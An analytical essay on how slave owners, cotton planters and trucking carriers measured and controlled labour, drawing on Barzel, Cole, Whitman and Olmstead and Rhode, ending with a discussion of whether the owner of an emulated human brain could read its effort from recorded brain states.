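If the price of freedom followed a slave's recent earnings, he had a strong temptation to earn less. At 8% interest, a slave with twenty working years left could lower his price by about \$295 by bringing in \$30 a year less. Barzel concludes that an owner could gain by announcing that he would never sell any slave their freedom, since his slaves would then have nothing to gain by looking less valuable. But the owner would also lose the extra work that slaves did in the hope of buying their freedom.

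This is the ratchet problem again, with a price in place of a quota, and the remedy is the same. The owner must fix the price in advance and not change it. Once a slave knows that freedom will cost \$500 however well he works, he can show his full ability.

Some owners doubted that slaves who expected freedom would work well. *The Price of Freedom* (Whitman 1997), a history of slavery and manumission in Baltimore and rural Maryland, describes the case of John, a slave whom Joseph Blackiston sold to Thomas Granger in 1797 for seven years. Blackiston meant to free John afterwards, but Granger asked him not to, for fear that John would learn he was to be free and "behave amiss". Granger had granted delayed freedom to eight of his own slaves. When the seven years were up, Granger refused to let John go. John complained to Blackiston, who then freed him by deed.

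John had been promised freedom on a set date, so hard work would not bring it any closer, which helps explain Granger's fear. Other Maryland owners tied freedom to conduct. Edward Griffith promised eight adolescents their freedom at thirty, or at twenty-five if they served faithfully. Edward Wrotten promised to free a man named David after six years, but only once David had made up every day he had been ill. Since Wrotten would decide what counted as illness, David had a reason to keep working when he was sick.

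### Rates and prices

Moes's several partial counts of self-purchase vary widely. Of about 12,000 people whom the Colonization Society sent to Africa, only 344 had bought their own freedom. In two districts of Cincinnati in 1835, 476 of 1,129 former slaves had done so. Cincinnati was across the river from slave territory, and people who could raise the price of their freedom could probably also afford to move there, so its share is a poor guide to the South as a whole.

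Moes accepted that self-purchase played only a minor part in the South and attributed this to racial prejudice, restrictive laws, and owners who did not see how much they could gain. The last reason is hard to reconcile with any theory in which owners maximise their wealth. Barzel's theory does not need it, since most slaves did field work that owners could enforce at little cost. Cole supports Moes with the good point that state legislatures would have had no need to ban manumission if it had been a poor incentive. But the legislatures may have been thinking of owners who freed people for reasons of conscience.

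Baltimore was the main exception, and by 1830 four fifths of its black residents were legally free. In the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, a man enslaved for life sold for \$300 to \$350 in Maryland, as much as a Baltimore day labourer earned in fifteen or sixteen months. About a quarter of the city's manumission deeds mention a payment, which ranged from a token dollar to \$500. Some buyers paid in instalments. William Carroll had to pay \$500 within five years and at least \$80 in each year, so if he paid only the minimum, he would owe \$180 in the last year. If he fell behind, he would lose his freedom and the money he had already paid.

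Religion explains less of this than we might expect. Whitman compared the names of Baltimore manumitters with the membership lists of Quaker and Methodist congregations and could link fewer than a tenth of the manumissions to either. Some manumitters also weren't giving up slavery. At least 68 of the 757 people who filed deeds before 1825 later bought slaves, and the true number was probably higher because the records are incomplete.

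In Cuba, a slave could ask a court to set his price and could then pay it in instalments. This practice, called *coartación*, began as a custom in the seventeenth century and became law in the eighteenth. If the owner sold him, the new owner had to respect the fixed price and the payments already made. These rules protected the slave from an owner who might raise the price after seeing how fast he could earn, although few Cuban slaves reached freedom this way.

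Spain applied the same rule in Louisiana. If owner and slave disagreed about the price, each could name an assessor and the court would name a third. Only about one purchase in seven needed a court's help. After the United States took over in 1803, Louisiana abolished the right to sue for freedom, and Cole used the change of government to test whether the rule affected prices.

Cole compared 400 manumissions with 5,512 ordinary slave sales between 1770 and 1820, limited to people aged thirty or over. The comparison allowed for age, sex, colour, African birth, disease, artisan skills, place and date. Under Spanish rule, people paid about the market price for their freedom. Under American rule they paid about 17% more, or about 20% more when Cole matched each group of manumitted people with similar slaves. Over the same period, manumissions fell by about two thirds relative to slave sales.

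It makes sense that the price rose, because an owner who could no longer be taken to court could charge what he liked. But the matched comparison for the American period includes only 58 manumissions. As a check, Cole chose years at random and treated them as the American period. In 73 of 1,000 trials, the premium was at least as large as the real one, so the result could be a coincidence.

People who bought their freedom may also have been unusually able, and so worth more than the records show. Cole replies that this could not explain a premium that appeared only after 1803. I think it could explain some of the premium.

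When slaves lost the right to sue, fewer of them bought their freedom, and those who did may have had the most unusual earning power.

The Louisiana records also show how people became free:

| Share of manumissions | New Orleans, before 1804 | New Orleans, 1804–1820 | Rural, before 1804 | Rural, 1804–1820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-purchase | 19.5% | 14.9% | 10.3% | 8.3% |
| Purchase by someone else | 22.2% | 16.5% | 11.2% | 25.0% |
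| Grant by a living owner | 33.7% | 47.6% | 51.6% | 43.8% |
| Grant by will | 15.1% | 9.7% | 13.3% | 11.5% |

When someone else paid, a relative did so nine times out of ten. Often a whole family was the buyer. In Baltimore, a free black woman named Dianna Howard bought and freed three men, probably her husband and two sons, perhaps with money that all four had earned.

### Cash, contact and flight

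In the West Indies, artisans and domestic servants were more likely than field hands to gain their freedom. Barzel's theory fits the artisans, whose work was hard to police. But he admits that he can't predict which kinds of slaves would buy themselves, and he quotes the historian Jerome Handler's simpler explanation that artisans and servants had more personal contact with their owners and more chances to get cash.

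Dari-Mattiacci's comparison of Roman and Atlantic slavery has the same difficulty. He expects owners to have freed people most often in jobs where effort was hard to judge, and the broad pattern in both places fits this. But an enslaved Roman who ran his owner's shop also handled money and saw his owner regularly, so Handler's explanation predicts much the same pattern.

Self-purchase certainly required cash, but that conflicts less with Barzel's explanation than it seems to. Artisans had cash largely because their owners let them keep some of what they earned, and owners may have allowed this because policing was costly. Cash also wasn't enough by itself, since some field hands in Liberty County, Georgia, owned hundreds of dollars' worth of livestock and were still slaves when the Union army arrived. But Georgia law restricted manumission, so we can't tell whether their owners would have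 sold them their freedom.

Contact with the owner is a more serious rival explanation, especially for domestic servants, who worked where their owners could see them. It clearly mattered when owners freed people without payment. Among such grants in Louisiana for which Cole could determine a reason, about 41% involved someone who was probably the owner's child. Bodenhorn found that height, complexion and sex were the main influences on the age at which people gained their freedom. Height may reflect a person's value as a worker, but complexion suggests kinship or prejudice, and neither has much to do with the cost of judging effort.

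Cole's records can't separate these explanations, because fewer than 2% of the manumission documents mention a skill. A better test would compare two groups of slaves who could earn equally well and saw their owners equally often, but whose work differed in how easily an owner could check it.

Whitman's evidence suggests that Baltimore owners also feared losing slaves altogether. Owners of seven or more slaves freed about three per thousand each year, barely a third of the rate for the whole city. An owner with many slaves could absorb the loss of one runaway, while an owner with a single slave might be ruined. Women made up about a tenth of the city's slaveholders but granted between 20% and 25% of its manumissions, and they typically had far less other wealth than male owners. For such owners, a promise of freedom served as insurance against escape. Barzel can count preventing escape as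 a policing cost, but it is a different cost from that of measuring effort.

### Why a slave would trust the owner

Moses Grandy, an enslaved boatman in North Carolina, paid for his freedom three times. In his 1843 narrative, he describes paying \$600 to his owner, James Grandy, who tore up the receipts, kept putting off the free papers, and then sold him to a man named Trewitt for another \$600. Moses paid Trewitt \$600 for his freedom too, but Trewitt had mortgaged him, and a creditor, Enoch Sawyer, took him when the debt went unpaid. A sea captain, Edward Minner, then bought him for \$650 and let him go free, and Moses paid him back, which brought the total he had spent to \$1,850.

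Close contact didn't protect Moses from James Grandy. An owner's concern for his reputation might have, if he had other slaves whose work depended on believing him. Suppose an owner cheats a slave worth $V$ who has paid in full. His $n$ other slaves stop trusting him, and he loses the extra income $g$ that hope had been drawing from each of them every year. At interest rate $r$, he has no reason to cheat if

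$$V \le \frac{ng}{r}$$

If the slave is worth \$600, hope brings in \$10 a year from each of the others, and the interest rate is 8%, the owner needs at least five other slaves before honesty pays. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out the chance that the cheated slave will run away.)

Four fifths of Baltimore's slaveholders had fewer than five slaves, so by this reasoning most of them could not have relied on reputation to make their promises believable. Yet small owners freed slaves most readily. Something else, most likely the county court, must have given slaves confidence in these owners.

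In Maryland, an owner could not revoke a promise of future freedom once he had filed the deed. If he tried to, the slave could petition for freedom. After 1817, slaves who were due to be freed also could not legally be sold out of the state, beyond the reach of Maryland's courts. Whitman argues that owners bound themselves this way partly to make their promises credible, so that slaves would commit fully to the bargain.

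Many owners tried to get the benefit without giving up the power. They made their promises orally, or wrote a deed and delayed filing it. In 1796 the legislature required owners to file within six months, and many then filed in the sixth month. In 1833 it weakened the protection by letting courts sell even a slave with a deed promising his freedom out of the state for running away or for "notoriously vicious or turbulent" conduct. The buyer was supposed to respect the deed, but opponents of the law pointed out that a slave trader would soon get rid of it.

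Slaves and owners also found ways to reduce the risk without a court. Under what historians call benevolent slaveholding, a slave gave the purchase money to a free black person he trusted, who became his owner in name and let him live as he liked. This avoided laws against manumission, but his safety depended on the friend's honesty, and he could pass to another owner when the friend died. Alexander Hays got his freedom on credit and after seven years had paid \$550 plus interest. This moved the risk to his former owner, who had to trust Hays to go on paying.

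Roman owners risked less by giving credit, because a freedman usually owed services to his former owner and often kept working for him. An owner who wanted a willing business agent for years to come also had a reason not to cheat him. But Roman law allowed former owners to re-enslave freedmen for ingratitude, and Whitman says that Cuban owners had a similar power. Maryland owners had no such power, which helps explain why they attached so many conditions to the years before freedom.

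### Conditional freedom in Brazil

Brazilian owners often granted freedom on a condition, such as serving until the owner died or his daughter married. Sidney Chalhoub reports in his chapter of *Global Histories of Work* (ed. Eckert, 2016) that such grants typically made up 30 to 40% of manumissions. Until 1871, Brazilian law also allowed owners to revoke freedom for ingratitude, so a freed person had to stay on good terms with a former owner.

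Lawyers disagreed about whether a person with conditional freedom was already free. In 1857 the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers debated the case of a woman who had a child while still serving out her condition. Two members, Caetano Soares and Perdigão Malheiro, argued that she had become free on the day of the grant and only owed some work, so her child was free. The Institute's president, Teixeira de Freitas, replied that under Roman law she remained a slave until she met the condition, so her child was a slave too. Soares and Malheiro pointed out that this left the child worse off than the mother, who knew she would eventually be free.

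Pompeu had lived with this uncertainty for years. His mother, Lauriana, had received her freedom on condition that she serve her owner until he died, which he did in 1842. Pompeu was born after the grant but remained a slave. He trained as a tailor, later learned to drive a coach, and was bought and sold. He petitioned for his freedom in August 1860 and did not get a final decision until July 1863. Lauriana's continuing tie to her former owners' family helped him, because one of their relatives acted for him in court. But Chalhoub suspects that the same family had earlier kept her children as slaves and then sold them or divided them among heirs.

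As slavery collapsed in Brazil in the late 1880s, many planters offered freedom in return for several more years of work, and the government considered making this arrangement law for everyone. Slaves left the coffee plantations in huge numbers between September 1887 and April 1888, in part because of that plan. The promise of freedom in three years is worth much less to someone who can leave now. Brazil abolished slavery in May 1888 without requiring further service.

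### Possession or right

Barzel would say that Moses Grandy had some economic right to his savings and his future freedom, because he had some chance of enjoying them. Geoffrey Hodgson objected to this usage in the *Journal of Institutional Economics* in 2015, arguing that a right exists only where institutions such as courts uphold the claim, and that control without such recognition is mere possession. On Hodgson's view, Moses possessed \$600 and had been promised his freedom, but had no right to either.

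Barzel replied in the same journal that he had not confused economic rights with legal rights, because he had always defined them separately. He wanted a term for the expectations that people act on.

Whether we call what a slave had a weak right or mere possession makes little difference to predicting how hard he would work. Moses worked and saved because he believed James Grandy, and he would have done so whichever term we use. Cole's results from Louisiana also fit either term. Barzel can say that *coartación* strengthened slaves' economic rights, and Hodgson can say that it gave them a right where they had had none.

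Hodgson's distinction is more useful for explaining what happened when a third person became involved. He stresses that people can borrow against legal property but not against things they merely possess. Trewitt could mortgage Moses because he had legal title to him, and Sawyer's claim as a creditor then took priority over everything Moses had paid. An economist who looked only at the dealings between Trewitt and Moses would miss this danger. In Baltimore, Edward and Elizabeth Brown had legal title to themselves, and in 1819 they mortgaged their freedom for a one-year loan of \$400, agreeing to serve the lender for five years if they failed to repay it. No record shows that they ever cleared the debt.

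The cattle that slaves kept on the Georgia coast are harder for Hodgson to classify. Other slaves and many owners accepted that the slave who kept an animal was entitled to it, which is more than possession, but no court would have enforced that claim against an owner who wanted the animal.

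## Work that was cheap to measure

If owners conceded control because supervision was expensive, they should have conceded least where they could check work cheaply. They should also take control back when checking gets cheaper. Cotton plantations can test the first prediction, because planters could weigh what each person picked. Testing the second requires a case where someone introduced a new way to measure work, and two economists found one in American trucking.

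### Gang labour

Rice planters measured hoeing by staking out plots. Most inland cotton planters lined people up instead. Olmsted saw nearly two hundred slaves cross a Mississippi Valley field in parallel lines while a driver threatened them with a whip. Olmstead and Rhode (2015), in *Were Antebellum Cotton Plantations Factories in the Field?*, repeat Olmsted's remark that they did not pause even when riders charged past. (Alan Olmstead, the economist, is a different person from Frederick Law Olmsted, the traveller.)

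When enslaved people hoed in a line and started level, the driver could spot slack work by looking for whoever had fallen behind, without knowing how fast each person could hoe. In an interview with HistoryNet, the historian Edward Baptist describes planters naming the fastest hoers "captains" and forcing squads of ten or twelve to keep up with them. The planter then had to judge how hard one person was working instead of twelve. But a captain who held back could slow the whole squad without anyone falling behind.

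Gangs made workers easier to watch, but Barzel points out that an owner must monitor effort continuously, whereas he can wait until the job is done to check the quality of output. This is why the hands in Olmsted's other story could stop working whenever the overseer rode to the far end of the line. An overseer could also judge pace from the line much more easily than care, since a person could keep up with the others by leaving weeds behind.

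Fogel compared the gang to an assembly line and credited it with much of the plantation's productivity. Olmstead and Rhode (2008), in *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, examined hundreds of cotton books and plantation journals and found almost no one at the time who praised gangs for their productivity. This is surprising if gangs were so valuable, though planters may not have bothered to praise something they took for granted.

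### Weighing the day's cotton

Cotton picking was not gang work, as even Fogel and Engerman agreed. Pickers differed widely in skill, and a planter could easily weigh what each one brought in. He had good reason to, because on most cotton plantations picking took more labour than any other job and limited how much cotton he could grow. In the early 1820s, one person could pick only half to three quarters of the acreage that he or she could plant and tend.

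J. W. Monett, a Mississippi doctor, described the evening routine in the 1830s. After the weighing, the overseer called up everyone on his slate who had brought in less than their usual amount, and anyone without a good enough excuse got ten, twenty or fifty lashes. A low weight could result from illness or a poor patch of cotton as well as idling, so the overseer had to decide which excuses to believe, though Monett thought that only people who had idled were punished. Marketplace (2018) reports a case from the historian Caitlin Rosenthal in which field workers might receive a lash for every pound they were short.

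*Working in the Cotton Fields* reproduces a passage about the weighing by Solomon Northup, a free man whom kidnappers sold into slavery. He says that no slave ever approached the gin-house with a basket of cotton except in fear. A slave who brought too little was punished, and one who brought ten or twenty pounds too much would probably get a larger task the next day. Barzel thought owners would avoid this ratchet effect by giving everyone the same quota. But Monett's overseer also judged people against their own usual amount, so at least some cotton planters set individual standards.

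Planters recorded the weights, and some used account books with printed forms as early as the 1810s. The best-known book, by the nurseryman and farm journalist Thomas Affleck, first appeared in 1847 and soon came in three sizes, for plantations with up to 40, 80 or 120 slaves. Affleck hoped to sell 5,000 copies a year of his cotton and sugar books. In one of these books, two pages for one week in October 1860 list about 260 weights for 54 people on a Mississippi plantation.

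Rosenthal (2018) argues in *Accounting for Slavery* that planters practised an early form of scientific management, recording what each person produced and experimenting with how they allocated people between crops. She became interested in these records after Stanley Engerman gave her a copy of Affleck's book, according to Harvard Magazine's *When Capital Trumps Labor*.

The books also let owners check on overseers. In 1834 President Andrew Jackson wrote from Washington to his son in Tennessee about a disappointing crop. He had expected 180,000 to 200,000 pounds of unginned cotton and got no more than 120,000. He told his son to have every hand's daily picking entered in a cotton book and to hold the overseer responsible for its accuracy. Such a book let even an absentee owner check on his overseer, although the overseer still recorded the numbers.

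A single day's weight is hard to interpret, because rain and unripe cotton reduce what anyone can pick. Comparing pickers helps with this. As a simple illustration, suppose that picker $i$ brings in

$$w_i = e_i + d$$

pounds, where $e_i$ depends on the picker's skill and effort and $d$ on the day's conditions, which are the same for everyone in the field. If $\bar w$ and $\bar e$ are the averages for all the pickers, then

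$$w_i-\bar w = e_i-\bar e$$

Comparing slaves' output with one another's removed the effect of the weather, but it also hid any slowdown that everyone joined. According to Marketplace, Rosenthal found that slaves often secretly coordinated to lower their total output. Many planters compared the total with earlier years, but then they had to guess how much of the difference was due to the weather.

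Picked cotton was easy to weigh, and planters controlled pickers closely, as Barzel's theory predicts. Inland planters often set a minimum weight but kept people picking until dark even after they had met it. A finished rice plot was also easy to check, yet rice planters let people go home once their task was done. When output is easy to measure, a planter can fix the amount and leave the slave the rest of the day, or he can use the record to demand more. Barzel's theory doesn't clearly predict which he will choose. Custom and slaves' resistance kept rice tasks from growing, and planters on newly settled cotton land may have faced less of both.

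### Whips or seeds

Olmstead and Rhode collected picking records from 142 plantations, with 704,800 daily entries for 6,200 enslaved people. They estimate that the average amount picked per person per day about quadrupled, from 28 pounds in 1801 to 114 pounds in 1862. Some popular accounts give much larger figures. Searchable Museum's *A Punishing System* gives a daily requirement of three to five sacks of 75 to 100 pounds each. Even the minimum, 225 pounds, is about double the 1862 average.

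The rise was faster in the newer cotton states than in the original colonies:

| Upland cotton | Pounds per picker per day, 1811 | Pounds per picker per day, 1862 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original colonies | 38.7 | 84.4 | 1.52% |
| Newer states | 42.3 | 125.4 | 2.13% |

Olmstead and Rhode attribute most of the growth to new varieties of cotton. In 1806 a visitor to Mexico City obtained seeds, and a neighbour in Natchez, Mississippi, planted and tested them. Breeders crossed the descendants of Mexican plants with local cotton to get larger bolls that were easier to pick. The new seeds spread through the South in the 1820s and 1830s, when picking rates in the newer states rose fastest.

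Olmstead and Rhode also tested whether planters had become better managers. People in larger picking crews did pick more on average, but this advantage disappeared when each plantation was compared with itself over time. Picking rates also barely changed for Sea Island cotton, the coastal crop, which had no comparable breakthrough in ease of picking. If planters had learned to drive people harder, picking rates should have risen on the coast too.

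Baptist disagrees, arguing in his book *The Half Has Never Been Told* that torture was the ultimate cause of the increase. He says planters whipped people who missed their quotas and raised the quotas of those who exceeded them, so slaves had to keep finding faster ways to pick, such as using both hands. In *Correcting an Incorrect “Corrective”* (2015), he accepts that better seeds played some part but rejects the Sea Island comparison. Coastal slaves worked by the task, so the two regions differed in how owners managed labour as well as in what they planted.

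The sociologist John Clegg, one of Baptist's targets, raised a fair objection to the comparison in the comments under Baptist's post. He said that planters generally set tasks for picking in both regions, and that inland planters punished people for falling short instead of rewarding them with free time. At least one South Carolina planter, John Edwin Fripp, did not treat the task as a limit. In October 1858 he hit nearly all his pickers because they were covering no more than a task a day. Another commenter objected that Sea Island fibre was delicate and fast picking could ruin it, so planters there may not have wanted more speed.

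The case for seeds doesn't depend on evidence from the coast. On the Stirling plantation in Louisiana in 1847, slaves picked a new variety called Mastodon on four of 86 days. They picked 32% more on those days, after allowing for who was picking and the time of year. The pickers and the owner were the same, and the owner is unlikely to have become much more violent on exactly those four days. The sample is small, but comparing days on one plantation isolates the effect of the plant better than any comparison between regions.

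Records from Oakland, another Louisiana plantation, include some free workers. In the 1810s, slaves there picked an average of 74 pounds a day in October. On two October days in 1866, after slavery had ended, twenty freed men and women averaged 157 pounds. That is more than twice as much, though two days may not be typical.

Clegg also asked why owners in 1800 would have settled for a quarter of the cotton if more violence alone could have got them the rest. Owners were already violent in 1800. Sugar planters in the Caribbean and Brazil tortured people for centuries without similar growth in productivity. Olmstead and Rhode (2018), in *Cotton, slavery, and the new history of capitalism*, go further and accuse Baptist and two other historians of mishandling evidence.

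I think seeds explain most of the growth. Violence still helps explain how much people picked in any given year, and Clegg agrees that they would have picked less without it. Northup and others described how planters used the scale to decide whom to whip.

Planters could weigh a basket of cotton as well in 1801 as in 1862, so the growth in picking is not evidence that measuring got cheaper. Printed account books made records easier to keep, but growth was already slowing by the 1850s, when Affleck was selling his. The evidence from cotton therefore shows what owners did when measurement was cheap, but not how they would respond to a fall in its cost.

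### Prizes and garden plots

Cotton planters used rewards as well as the whip. Fogel and Engerman described daily and weekly races between teams of pickers, with prizes for the winners. Olmstead and Rhode think these contests were far less common than historians have suggested, though Rosenthal also found records of them and of rewards of extra food or clothing.

A planter who could weigh every basket might still offer a prize because he didn't know how much a person could pick. He could use the whip to enforce an amount he had already seen, while a prize might persuade someone to show that they could pick more. But if he then raised the winner's quota, as Northup would have expected, winning could leave a picker far worse off despite the prize. Free workers had less to fear from winning, and James Henry Hammond's plantation records mention a picking contest in 1873, eight years after slavery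 ended.

The cotton scale also didn't help planters supervise the food patches that Barzel mentions, which slaves worked in their own time. So even a planter who made no concessions during the picking season might leave slaves some control over the rest of their lives.

### Computers in trucks

Some American truck drivers own their trucks, and others drive company trucks. Trucking companies traditionally knew whether a truck had arrived on time but not how the driver had treated it on the way. Drivers often liked to go fast, which wore out the engine, and then take a long break. Drivers who owned their trucks had a reason to look after them, because they paid for repairs and kept the resale value.

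But drivers who owned their trucks could refuse jobs. To avoid an empty return trip, a carrier's dispatcher looks for a return load, known as a backhaul, near the truck's destination. By industry convention, an owner-driver could turn it down and drive away. A company driver could quit too, but would have to leave the truck behind and find another way home. So when drivers owned their trucks, the carrier got better driving but had to haggle more.

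In the late 1980s carriers began installing on-board computers. The simplest kind, a trip recorder, cost about $500 and recorded speed, acceleration and fuel use. More expensive systems also reported the truck's location and carried messages. The computers let a carrier see how an employee drove, which removed one of the main reasons for having drivers own their trucks.

Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, used government surveys to test whether driver ownership then fell. The surveys covered 19,308 trucks in 1987, when almost none had computers, and 35,204 in 1992. The share of trucks that belonged to their drivers fell from 14.6% to 10.1%:

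| Usual distance from base | Driver-owned, 1987 | Driver-owned, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 miles | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| 50 to 200 miles | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| Over 200 miles | 21.1% | 13.9% |

Long trips give drivers the most opportunity to speed and rest, so computers should matter most there. Driver ownership did fall by the most percentage points for long trips. But the largest proportional fall was for trips under 50 miles, where only about 7% of company drivers had computers, so something else must also have been reducing driver ownership.

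To separate the effect of computers from other changes, Baker and Hubbard grouped trucks by state, cargo, trailer and distance. One group was trucks based in California that carried food long distances in refrigerated vans. Driver ownership fell most in the groups that adopted the most computers, and the relationship was strongest for long trips. Baker and Hubbard estimate that computers accounted for between a quarter and a half of the total fall.

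The lower estimate comes from this direct comparison. It could be wrong if carriers installed computers in parts of the business that were moving towards company drivers anyway. The higher estimate uses differences in cargo to deal with this problem. Carriers of petroleum and chemicals, for instance, had reasons to install computers that had little to do with who owned the truck, such as proving to insurers that the driver had been careful.

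The main results rely on 426 groups that had both kinds of driver in both years. When Baker and Hubbard used a simpler method on all 3,676 groups, the effect was small and could have been due to chance. They offer a reasonable explanation. Nearly half of these groups had no owner-drivers in either year, so their share of owner-drivers couldn't fall. For short trips, the main method gave a result in the wrong direction, which they attribute to a bias from grouping the trucks.

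Among long-distance trucks driven by company drivers, those with trip recorders went 0.29 miles further per gallon than those without. Among trucks driven by their owners, the difference was only 0.13 miles. Recorders help mechanics maintain any truck, so the extra 0.16 miles for company drivers probably reflects better driving. With fuel at a dollar a gallon, it would save about $620 a year on a truck that travels 100,000 miles, more than the recorder cost. The estimate is rough because few owner-drivers had recorders.

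Computers made effort easier to measure, but they reduced driver ownership less for logging and livestock trailers than for others. These trailers usually return empty, so driver ownership caused little trouble because there was no backhaul to argue about. This usefully refines Barzel's theory, since an owner who becomes able to measure effort still has no reason to take back a concession that does him no harm.

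Better information can also lead a company to hire out work instead of taking control of it, depending on what the information is used for. Baker and Hubbard (2003), in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, studied whether companies with goods to ship used their own trucks or hired a carrier. The monitoring features of on-board computers led companies to use their own trucks, while the features that helped dispatchers coordinate deliveries led them to hire carriers.

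### Workers who can quit

Truck drivers are free to leave, which limits what we can learn from them about slavery. A carrier that wants to replace owner-drivers with employees must offer terms that some drivers will accept. Baker and Hubbard assume that carriers and drivers choose the arrangement with the largest combined gain. A slave owner had no reason to count the slave's losses, so he might have taken back a concession even when doing so hurt the slave far more than it helped the owner.

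Olmstead and Rhode make a similar point about Frederick Taylor, the engineer whose time studies shaped modern factory management. Taylor knew that workers held back, as slaves did, for fear of being made to do more. But his workers could quit, so their managers had to worry about losing them much more than slave owners did about losing slaves. Olmstead and Rhode therefore think that Rosenthal's comparison of plantations to modern management is more misleading than helpful.

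Trucking is still good evidence for one part of Barzel's argument. It suggests that people give up control of valuable property because they can't see how others treat it, and that they keep more control once they can. It doesn't show how much violence an owner would use with the same information. I would expect a slave owner to take back more control than a carrier could, since slaves had so few ways to refuse, although several slaves on one Mississippi plantation did run away to avoid punishment for poor picking.

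Even a company driver with a computer in the cab kept some bargaining power. The dispatcher could see from the computer how the truck was moving, but when he needed someone to take an unpleasant load and had no other driver nearby, he still had to persuade the driver, promise better loads later, or sometimes pay extra.

### What the scale left out

Before trucks had computers, carriers measured arrival times, but drivers could arrive on time and still wear out the engine by speeding. Trip recorders let carriers measure speed as well. Cotton planters had a similar problem with weight, because a picker in a hurry could bring in leaves and dirt along with the cotton. Planters therefore also whipped people for "trashy" picking, which required someone to inspect the baskets as well as weigh them.

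Planters could easily look in a picker's basket, so they could control most of what mattered in ordinary picking. Careful seed selection was harder to check. Henry Vick, a Mississippi planter and breeder, had his most able slaves make special pickings every year from 1839, taking only the finest bolls from the largest and most productive plants. He grew the next year's seed crop from those bolls. If he had paid or punished these pickers by the pound, they would have had good reason to take whatever was nearest. He could see the results only after another growing season, and a poor crop might have been due to the picker, the soil or the weather.

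## Whether inspecting an emulated mind would measure its effort

Henry Vick had to wait for the next year's crop to judge how well his slaves had chosen seed, but the owner of an emulation could inspect the worker's mind directly. The computer running the emulation has to hold the complete state of its brain at every moment, and the owner could save all of it.

Inspecting an emulated mind can mean three things. *Recording* means saving the states of the emulated brain. *Interpreting* means working out from those states what the emulation was thinking, wanting or trying to do. *Judging* means deciding whether it could have done the work better. Owning the computer makes recording almost automatic, but not interpreting or judging, so a record alone may not solve the owner's problem.

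### Copying a brain without understanding it

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out a plan for building emulations that researchers in the field still use as a reference point. In a footnote they describe a system such as a brain as a state $x$ that changes from moment to moment by a rule $f$, given some input $I$, and that produces behaviour $O$ by another rule $g$:

$$x(t+1)=f(I,x(t)), \qquad O(t)=g(x(t))$$

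A simulation only has to produce the right behaviour, while an emulation also has to follow the same internal rule $f$ as the original, apart from a relabelling of the states.

The owner needs $x$ and $f$ to run the emulation, and can record an afternoon by saving every value of $x$. Interpreting that record takes another rule, $h$, which isn't needed to run the emulation. It turns an enormous list of voltages and synaptic strengths into a statement such as "she is stalling".

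Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that to emulate a brain, a builder needs a database of its parts and the local rules by which those parts affect one another, but mostly doesn't need to know why the brain has the structure it has. If some rhythm of firing across the brain helps people combine ideas, for example, a correct copy of the neurons will produce the rhythm even if nobody knows what it is for. They add that builders would need some understanding of how the brain functions to decide which data to collect and to test the result. But an owner could have an emulated engineer at work for years and know little more about what her brain states mean than we know about a colleague's.

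Inspection makes even less sense for a mere simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably make one up. There is no reason to expect its internal states to match the writer's, so an owner who examined them would learn very little about why the writer did anything.

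### Brain emulation in 2026

No one can yet emulate a human brain, or even a fly's. In September 2026 an international group published the wiring map, or *connectome*, of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. The map covers 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 2026). Januszewski and Jain (*A connectomics milestone*, 2026) call it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, and write that mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain is still out of reach.

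The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail by late 2025 was about a cubic millimetre, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. It contained around 16,000 cells, and people had fully checked only 104 of the neurons. Recent work on larval zebrafish cost roughly \$100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost \$8.6 trillion, and the true figure would probably be higher because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

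A map of the wiring also leaves out much of what an emulation needs. The missing facts include the exact strength of each connection, its delay and the electrical properties of each neuron (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Researchers could fill some of these gaps by recording a living brain, but Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had simultaneously recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at single-neuron resolution in any species. They also say that inferring function from structure is an unsolved problem.

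In March 2026 Michael Andregg, the chief executive of Eon Systems, announced *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) and reported "91% behavior accuracy". The company had connected a simple model of a fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, to a virtual body that walked, groomed itself and ate. Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more modest account. The model largely lacked learning and internal states such as hunger, and the team had chosen by hand how strongly the brain's signals would move the body.

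Mineault writes that "we have not uploaded flies". The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on emulation, objects in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the virtual body could already walk and groom, so even random signals could have produced something that looked like a fly. It argues that builders must compare activity inside the model with activity inside a living fly. That seems right, and Eon Systems doesn't treat the demonstration as proof that wiring alone is enough.

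The demonstration is more useful as an example of how recording differs from interpreting. The team could have saved every variable in its model, but it knew that activity in two types of neuron meant "turn" only because other researchers had studied those neurons in real flies. More than a thousand neurons carry signals from a fly's brain to its body, and the team used a handful. It also fed the model signals from a separate model of the fly's visual system, but it describes that activity as "decorative" because it barely affected what the fly did. Someone watching those neurons light up could easily have thought the fly was making a decision.

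Interpretation may improve a great deal. Sandberg and Bostrom expect emulations to be ideal for experiments in neuroscience, since a researcher could change one thing in an emulated brain and observe everything that follows. Scientists disagree about how much AI models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes a published exchange on the question between Mineault and the neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton. An owner who wanted to catch idlers might need only prediction, if some pattern of activity reliably went with idling. The owner would still have to establish that it did, which neuroscientists have found difficult in living people.

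### What neuroscientists can read of mental effort

Some of the difficulty of measuring mental effort comes from the instruments. Functional MRI detects changes in blood oxygen rather than the firing of neurons, and electroencephalography (EEG) picks up electrical activity through the scalp. *The impact of task complexity and self-regulated supports on cognitive load* reports an experiment that used EEG to gauge mental workload, in which the researchers had to ask people to keep their heads still. The owner of an emulation could read every emulated neuron directly and would have none of these problems.

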